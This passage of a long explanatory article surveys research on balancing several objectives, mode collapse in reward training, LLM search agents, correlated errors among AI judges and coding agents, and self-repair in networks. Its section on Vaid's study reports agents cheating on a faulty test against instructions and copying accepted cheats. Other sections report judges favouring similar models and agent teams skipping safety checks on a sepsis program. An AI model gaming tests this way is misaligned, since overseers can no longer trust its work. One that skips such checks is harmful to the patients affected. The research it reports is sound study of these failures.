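D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

In this formula, the largest shortfall matters far more than the others. If one level is 4 from its target, another is 1 away and the rest are on target, closing the smaller gap earns the single network only 0.03, while the matching module earns 1. The fixed level was 15 from its target. If the formula still applied, closing a gap of 1 in another need would have earned the single network about 0.002. The need it could not meet would have crowded out the rest in the reward itself, so a single network rewarded with a simple sum of the d² terms might have coped much better.

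Adding up Q-values also has a weakness. Each network in the modular agent learns the value of an action as if it will choose all later actions itself. Because it shares control with three other networks, it may overestimate what it will achieve. This did little visible harm with four equally important needs on a small grid, but the experiment does not show how well the method works when objectives conflict more sharply.

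### Language models with two objectives

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could balance objectives over many steps. They used two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a food supply that regrows faster when more is left |
| One target | Keep one internal level near a target despite random changes |
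| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two growing totals |

Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps. At every step, it saw the full history of its actions and their rewards, and replied with only one or two numbers. The researchers reported the rewards for each objective separately and never combined them.

Both models usually succeeded with one target. With two, they often managed well for dozens of steps and then drove one level far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by five units at a time, with occasional interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a step. The level ended 10,978 above the target. Near the end, the model was earning about 300 points a step for consumption and losing more than 100,000 for the excess.

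In the task with diminishing returns, the totals started at 110 for A and 120 for B. The reward for each was the increase in its logarithm (to base 1.01), and there was a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with three units for A and seven for B, which widened the gap. It then shifted its effort towards A, and by step 7 the totals were almost equal, at 149 and 151. But the shift continued, and from step 11 onwards the model gave A all 10 units every time:

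| Step | Units for A | Units for B | Total A | Total B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 113 | 127 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 128 | 142 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 149 | 151 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 186 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

By the task's formulas, the model earned about 254 points for its harvests. It would have earned about 337 if it had divided the same units so that the totals ended up equal. It also lost more than 21,000 points in imbalance penalties from step 11 onwards.

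Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour in this trial looks more like a loss of balance than the steady pursuit of one goal. It gave B 17 of the first 30 units, although B was already ahead, whereas an agent that cared only about A would have given A everything from the beginning. The instructions did not specify how to weigh the separate rewards, so such an agent could have done well by its own standard.

A hint that balancing the totals was beneficial improved performance but did not prevent every failure. In one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini started by giving each objective five units, then moved one unit per step from A to B until B received all 10. It continued giving B everything until the end, finishing with totals of 125 for A and 1,105 for B. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better in one of its trials with the hint, alternating between an even split and six units for A and finishing with totals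 of 659 and 571.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations for the runaway behaviour. A model may continue the pattern in its recent actions instead of following its instructions. It may fall back on maximising without limit when it is uncertain. Training may have combined rewards in a weighted sum, which often makes pursuing a single objective the best strategy. Or long repetition may gradually shift the model's internal activity, with effects that resemble boredom or stress in people. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives.

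Pattern repetition also best explains the details of the trials. GPT-4o mini's allocations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units to A form a simple number pattern, as does consumption that rises by five at a time. In the sustainability task, the same model settled into a rotation of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units while the food supply was at its maximum. By the task's formula, it could have harvested five units at every step without reducing the supply, so a drive to maximise does not explain this result.

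Researchers could test this by showing a model only the current totals and rewards, without the history, which the tasks don't require. The failures should mostly disappear if they came from imitating earlier actions. If a model still neglected one objective, its training would be a more likely cause.

*BioBlue* gives no overall failure rates, and some trials had no failures at all. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain their focus on individual trials in a forum post about the project, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. A model may neglect one objective in one trial and another in the next, so averaging the two trials would make it look balanced. This is a good reason to examine trials one by one, but they could still have counted how many failed.

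The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Even the February 2026 revision covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024 that do not reason at length before answering. Newer reasoning models follow expected value much more closely when choosing between gambles, and they might detect a penalty that grows at every step. But Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent as they take more actions, so better arithmetic may not be enough to keep a model balancing its objectives over a long task.

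## Does training for reward narrow a model's strategies?

Suppose developers train the courier agent with a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives by noon and 0 for each late one. The bridge and the tunnel are equally reliable, so the reward favours neither, but after enough training the agent may take the bridge every time. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a trained model concentrates on a few outputs although others are as good. The agent's goal stays the same, but it may have no other route ready if the bridge closes.

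### Why common answers become more common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a feedback loop. In their simplified model, an agent chooses directly between finished answers. Each answer i has a score z_i, and the agent gives it the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Training adjusts the scores to raise the expected reward, Σ p_k r_k. If it always moves them in the direction of steepest improvement, each score changes at the rate

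dz_i/dt = p_i a_i

Here a_i is the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the agent's current average reward. The factor p_i appears because the agent learns only from answers it produces, and it produces common answers more often. The odds between two answers then change according to

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two answers are equally good and better than average, training reinforces the more common one more often. This increases its lead over the other, so training then reinforces it even more often.

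Suppose the courier agent starts by taking the bridge on 30% of trips, the tunnel on 20%, and a slow road that always makes the parcel late on the other 50%. The equation then gives these results:

| Parcels on time | Bridge trips per tunnel trip |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 12.8 |

The loop never stops, but it slows down because the advantage of a punctual delivery shrinks as punctual deliveries become more common. Reaching 99% takes roughly eight times as much training as reaching 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes roughly nine times as much as reaching 99%.

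The loop can also favour a worse answer for a time. If the agent gives an answer with a reward of 0.9 on 60% of attempts, an answer with a reward of 1 on 10%, and answers with no reward on the rest, its average reward is 0.64. The score of the common answer then rises at a rate of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.64) = 0.156, and that of the better one at only 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036. The better answer catches up only when the average reward nears 0.9, and developers may have stopped training by then.

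Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. They trained an agent with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with others in a group, and added an entropy bonus. The agent found both destinations early on, but by the end of training nearly every attempt went to the one with 35 paths.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. This cancels the factor p_i, and the scores change at the rate

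dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k

The probabilities stop changing when p_i = r_i/Σ r_k, so each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%. In practice, the training program estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in the group.

On the grid, the remedy kept both destinations in use. Sinha and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of puzzle, each with a known list of valid solutions. The model's answers covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions after ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% with the remedy.

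The remedy suits these puzzles because each answer earned a reward of either 1 or 0. With partial rewards, it could lead the agent to give mostly inferior answers. If one answer were worth 1 and a hundred others were worth 0.5 each, the agent would give the best answer only 2% of the time. The remedy is also hard to apply to long texts, where almost every answer is unique and its frequency provides little information.

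### Is the reward or the learning rule to blame?

The narrowing must come from the learning rule, although the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper names expected return as the cause. If a bridge and a tunnel earn the same reward, an agent that always takes the bridge has the same expected return as one that alternates between them, so maximising expected return doesn't require settling on one route.

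In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider a different rule, an ideal update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. They prove that this update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. If a courier agent went from 50% to 90% punctuality in this way, it would take the bridge on 54% of trips and the tunnel on 36%, which is still 1.5 to 1.

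Real updates are noisy because they depend on the few answers the model happened to produce. To isolate the effect of this noise, Huang and colleagues study a model that receives a reward of 1 for everything it writes. Its updates average to zero, but each one moves its parameters a little. Under the researchers' assumptions, entropy is a concave function of the parameters, so by Jensen's inequality these random movements lower it on average. Similarly, one variant of a gene can take over a small population of animals by luck. The argument also applies when every answer earns −1, although the most common answers are then penalised most often. Huang and colleagues predicted that entropy would mostly rise in that case but occasionally drop sharply, and they observed such drops.

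An earlier experiment shows the same effect. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to find paths between points on a map of 100 locations, with a reward of 1 for every valid path. After the network reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, the number of different valid paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling until it had only one for each pair of points. Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop cannot explain that last stage, because when every answer earns 1, every advantage is zero and only noise remains.

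Many current methods avoid this late narrowing because they compare answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right. They can still narrow the model's strategies earlier, while it is making mistakes.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers often add a penalty for leaving the original model. The trained policy π then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

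where π₀ is the original model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The odds between two answers are therefore their original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the original model was equally likely to give two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.1 the odds are e¹ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model still gives the lower-reward answer 27% of the time. At β = 0.01 they are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so a weak penalty can let the model collapse almost entirely onto one answer even when the rewards are nearly equal.

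If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the odds between them stay the same, whatever the value of β. A model that reached this optimum would therefore keep its original mix of equally good answers permanently, although Sinha and colleagues hold that such penalties only delay collapse. If the original model preferred the bridge by 1,000 to 1, the trained model would too.

Wang and colleagues derive a similar formula for their path-finding network, in which the chance that a step leads to success replaces the reward. They say the penalty keeps a valid but rare step from disappearing, but also prevents it from becoming common when it should. In their experiments, stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy.

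### What reasoning training does to variety

Entropy is the easiest sign of narrowing to measure, but it can mislead. In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported that a reasoning model's entropy falls roughly in line with its gains in accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain part of this by splitting the entropy H of a model's answers into

H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

where ρ is accuracy, H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies of the correct and incorrect answers, and h(ρ) is a small term for whether the answer is correct. Incorrect answers are usually several times more varied. If H⁺ is 20 and H⁻ is 60, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers the total from about 41 to 24, even if the correct answers remain exactly as varied as before. A model can therefore lose much of its entropy just by making fewer kinds of mistake.

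Counting distinct correct solutions avoids this problem. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench for this purpose. Its tasks include colouring graphs, writing Python code and planning under constraints. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents, so new wording does not count as a new solution. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same question differ:

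1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is solution c's share of the correct answers. In the courier example, this chance falls from 0.48 at the start to 0.13 at 99.9% punctuality.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task, using three methods. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The sharpest drop was in Python problems, where the model could solve 73 of 128 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

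Leading models are narrow too. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even in 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found only one to four of several hundred solutions. Across the first three levels of difficulty, seven leading models answered 99% of questions correctly, and two correct answers to the same question differed 23% of the time. Correct answers from one model with fewer than two billion parameters differed 57% of the time. These results do not show that training for reward made the leading models narrow, because the researchers could not test them before that training.

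Narrowing matters little when a user needs only one correct answer and gets it. It matters more on problems the model often fails, because repeating a failed attempt doesn't help. Independent attempts raise the chance of success, as the courier agent's extra copies of a document did.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time because it switches between methods. Its success rate is 30% with one attempt per problem and 99.7% with 16. If training makes it always use a method that solves one problem and never the other, its success rate becomes 50% however many attempts it gets. This is higher than its earlier rate with one attempt, but about half its earlier rate with 16.

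Researchers have seen this pattern in practice. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning training reduced the diversity of a model's solutions and its chance of solving a problem when given many attempts. Huang and colleagues trained a small model with 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Without a penalty, it did better on tests that resembled the training problems, but its results collapsed on much harder ones.

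Longer training does not have to narrow what a model can solve. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in code and 55 in logic puzzles. The researchers sampled answers with more randomness than usual and added a small penalty for diverging from a reference model. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty kept the model close to that copy instead of the original. In one case, replacing the reference reversed a sharp decline in coding performance.

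A score based on one attempt per problem can rise because a model solves new problems or because it solves old ones more reliably. A rise of 55 points probably means the model learned to solve some puzzles it could not solve before, but confirming this would require a test with many attempts per puzzle. Wang and colleagues' network provides clearer evidence that training for reward can add solutions. It explored and found valid paths that were missing from its original examples, and it became better at connecting pairs of points it had never seen. Its accuracy on those pairs fell again once it had lost most of the variety in its paths. Prolonged training therefore seems to widen a model's abilities as long as the model keeps trying different things.

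### What it costs to keep variety

An entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy learning, rewards variety among wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and there are a million wrong answers for every right one. Even with a small bonus (α = 0.1), the policy that maximises reward plus bonus is right only about 2% of the time. A bonus small enough to avoid this may be too weak to prevent collapse in training. In another of Sinha and colleagues' grids, GRPO concentrated on one of four equally good regions despite an entropy bonus.

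d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model and found that models that kept more variety generally solved fewer problems. The exceptions were Python and a recipe-planning task, where the original model was already varied enough for the penalty to work well. Huang and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only to changes in the mix of correct answers, so the model isn't penalised for giving fewer wrong ones. On mathematics problems, it kept about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty did, with higher accuracy.

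Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead train a model to match a distribution of rewards. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer o_i receives the target share

exp(r(o_i)/α) / Σ exp(r(o_j)/α)

Here a larger α spreads the shares more evenly. Training penalises the squared difference between these shares and the model's own relative preferences, so good answers in the group keep some probability even when another is slightly better. The researchers tested this on optimisation problems such as finding a short tour of many cities. Solution quality, measured against conventional solvers, was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and mathematical reasoning improved by 2%. Accuracy did not fall, but better solutions are only indirect evidence that the model kept more strategies.

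Another approach rewards an answer for differing from the others in a set. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method in which one model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer's diversity reward is its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, so two near-copies earn little however different the other four are. Only answers above a quality threshold qualify, because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing nonsense.

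The original model named 18 shades of blue in 100 attempts, and the trained model named 40. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points. One of the measures of diversity used the same kind of text comparison as a training reward, so it probably overstates the gain, and the count of shades is easier to trust. Users can leave out the role numbers when they want one ordinary answer.

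d'Aliberti and colleagues keep variety by making the model practise its earlier successes. Their program stores one example of every distinct correct solution the model finds, and regularly trains the model on all of them equally. A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times. In their smallest model, this raised the chance of success within eight attempts by 90% compared with ordinary training, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. When the researchers removed an option from a task, such as an ingredient or a colour, the retrained models were more likely to have a valid answer left. The method needs extra computation, and it can preserve only what the model has already found.

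Keeping variety therefore does not always reduce accuracy. The trade-off is worst for methods that protect all of a model's outputs, good or bad. Methods that first check whether an answer is good can preserve several strategies and often improve accuracy too. However, they need a reliable test of quality, which many real tasks lack.

### Language models as search agents

Developers increasingly use language models to search for better designs. The model proposes a candidate, a program scores it, and the model is given the score before proposing the next one. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during the search, so any narrowing comes from how it responds to its earlier candidates and their scores.

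Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, found that such a search can keep producing new candidates that all rest on the same idea. They call this "principle-level" collapse. In one of their tasks, a model writes short programs for graphics chips. Splitting the data into blocks and processing them in parallel is a principle, and each program that uses a different block size is a candidate.

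The researchers looked for three signs: the search used few principles, it stopped improving with at least 30% of its budget left, and its best result was far below a result others had achieved. Of 161 runs in chip programming, molecular design and the choice of monitoring points in a network, 55% showed all three. Another 23% showed weaker evidence.

To count principles, they used an effective number,

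N = exp(−Σ π_p ln π_p)

where π_p is the share of the best candidates that use principle p. If 49 of 50 candidates share one principle and the last uses another, N is only 1.1. In molecular design, the principle was the core structure of the molecule. For the four main models, the average effective number of cores among the best 50 molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. A standard measure of chemical diversity, which compares whole molecules, remained moderate, so an observer who relied on it could have missed most of the narrowing.

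Narrowing did no harm in some tasks. An optimiser that has found the best approach loses nothing by dropping the others. In a small network where the researchers could check every possible choice, the searches settled on few options but came within about 5% of the best result. In one chip-programming task, all 25 runs produced programs more than twice as fast as an expert's.

Weak first attempts may have helped cause the harmful narrowing. If the first program to use a new principle was slower than the current best, the model usually tried only a few more programs of that type. It did this even with the principle behind the experts' programs. A new approach often needs many improvements before it overtakes a refined old one, so a search that selects approaches by their first results will tend to reject it. The researchers caution that they found an association and did not test whether the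 weak starts caused the neglect.

Adding variety to the proposals did not reliably help. In molecular design, Ran and colleagues tried more random sampling, web searches and pairs of models, but 35 of 65 runs still showed strong signs of collapse. Telling the model a better principle had mixed results. With a hint from the start, one model matched the best known molecule on average, while another did slightly worse than without the hint. In chip programming, a named principle improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21. Knowing of a good strategy is evidently not enough if the model cannot carry it out well.

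*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a simpler setting. The study is mainly about optimising code, but the researchers also gave three language models 50 attempts to find the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function. The models tended to move in fairly straight lines. The distance between their first and last attempts was typically 50% to 70% of the total distance they covered, compared with about 14% for a random walk. When the researchers instead showed the models ten random points and asked for the next one, every model chose a point near the best so far, even when told to explore.

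This greedy approach worked well on functions with many good low points. On these, the language models beat CMA-ES, a standard method that samples around a promising region and adjusts its spread, in 82 of 100 cases on average. On problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were isolated, they beat it in only 40 of 100. In the code experiments, a conventional search program beat the language-model agent on about 70% of tasks with unusual input sizes. Redko and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on familiar solutions when they have little information about a task.

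Using separate agents for strategy and detail may help. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) found that a single model tended to settle too early when it had to decide both how much to explore and which point to try next. Giving each decision to a separate agent made the search more stable, but it still performed worse than conventional methods on a smooth test function. The experiment used only one language model and 30 attempts per run.

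None of these studies shows that training for reward made the models greedy. Researchers could find out by running the same searches with a model before and after that training.

### Keeping variety outside the model

A search can keep producing varied solutions even if the model inside it has a narrow range of strategies. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests score the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A separate program stores earlier solutions and chooses which ones to show the models next. Its design draws on MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method behind the robot's stored gaits, and on "island" methods, which develop several populations separately so that one successful solution cannot immediately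 replace all the others.

In such a system, the language model may greedily improve whichever program it is given, while the database selects the next program to improve. The search can then pursue several approaches at once, even though it has a single measure of success and nothing in the model favours variety. The designers build in the diversity, as they did for AlphaStar's league.

An archive of this kind could address the problem of weak first attempts. If it reserved a place for each principle, a slow program with a new approach would survive because it would compete only with others of its type. But as Ran and colleagues point out, an archive protects only the differences its designers chose to record, and only the approaches the search has already reached.

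PiEvo, one of the systems they tested, shows how easily designers could record the wrong kind of difference. It keeps an explicit list of principles, and it ended its molecular searches with an average of about 31 effective core structures among its best 50 molecules, far more than the other systems. Yet in one run, 90% of its last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around large rings, and its best result was worse than the other systems' averages. An archive sorted by core structure would have filled many cells with versions of the same strategy.

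## Do extra copies and models give real protection against failure?

A backup is useful only if it works when the main plan fails. Sending a second courier to the same wrong address doesn't help, so the protection depends on how often the alternatives fail together.

Suppose the courier firm has three AI checkers examine each delivery plan, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three err together with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each checker's mistakes come from one shared cause, such as an outdated map. The map misleads all three 5% of the time. In the remaining cases, each errs separately with probability 0.053, which brings its total back to 10%. With n checkers,

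P(all err) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^n

| Checkers | All err, if independent | All err, if half of mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With three checkers, the shared map makes a joint failure 50 times as likely, and adding more checkers can't bring the chance of a joint failure below 5%. Averaging a model's answers is limited in the same way, because it removes only the errors that differ between attempts.

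Researchers often convert a group of checkers into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example ρ is about 0.47, so the three checkers are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth only about 1/ρ, or 2.1.

### Models that make the same mistakes

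Using models from different companies seems an easy way to get independent checkers. But two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. To test for independence, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

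On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. After the researchers controlled for both factors, more accurate models were still more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

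Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. Independent models would agree 82% of the time, so if these two agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, κ rose strongly with accuracy.

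Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

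Neither study establishes why better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend. Faulty answer keys may explain some of it. If two models both correctly answer a question whose answer key is wrong, they will appear to share a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.20. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77,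 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding weaker models to a panel can make it more independent but may reduce its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding the five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent models. Yet the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the others, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three.

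The risk that every model fails at once can also be higher than the correlations between pairs suggest. Suppose three checkers each err 10% of the time, and any two err together 1% of the time, as if they were independent. All three could err together only 0.1% of the time, or 1% of the time if every joint error involves all three. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, no method of choosing among these models' answers, including voting, could have solved those 17 problems.

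### Programs written by different models

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the finished versions vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

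*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The researchers ran each of the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The researchers traced most of the shared faults to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

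Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each. A group in which two programs had the same fault was therefore no better than a typical program on its own.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied which kinds of variety help most. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model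 mattered much more than the language or the prompt. This fits the evidence of mode collapse, since a model that keeps returning to one solution will tend to repeat its faults.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because one copies another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

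Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents working in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. If three agents worked in turn and cheated at these rates, all three would cheat about 6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), compared with 0.03% if each cheated independently at the 7% rate.

A shared instruction could have a similar effect without any copying. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

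Agents sometimes copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the label "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. Vaid adds that the record also supplies working code for a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats at all.

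Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before anyone had accepted the cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Handing over to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

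Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

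### Checks that nobody makes

Adding agents can even reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

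The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 35 or 36 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It was five points or less for the other two models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Greater capability therefore did not reliably widen or narrow the gap.

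Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The researchers did not control the behaviours directly, so this is an association, and it was weaker in the recommender task.

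Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, reviewers for each piece of work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, but none of these worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The lead restored much of the missing testing and repair, while the specification seemed to make the agents' decisions more cautious. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

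Each of the eight programmers built only one part of the program, so they did not serve as eight independent checks. A team like this can have many agents without any of them checking the result.

### Repairs inside a single network

Redundancy also appears within a single language model. The components in each of the model's layers add their output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next token. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's score. To measure its full importance, researchers "ablate" it, usually by replacing its output with what it produces on an unrelated text, and see how far the score falls.

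If no later component reacted, the score would fall by exactly the direct effect. It often falls by less, and researchers call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the lost direct effect.

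*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model partly compensated when one of its layers was disabled. The model had seven billion parameters and was tested on completing 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a given player played. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, which carries information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more. Other layers that normally lowered the score of the most likely answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

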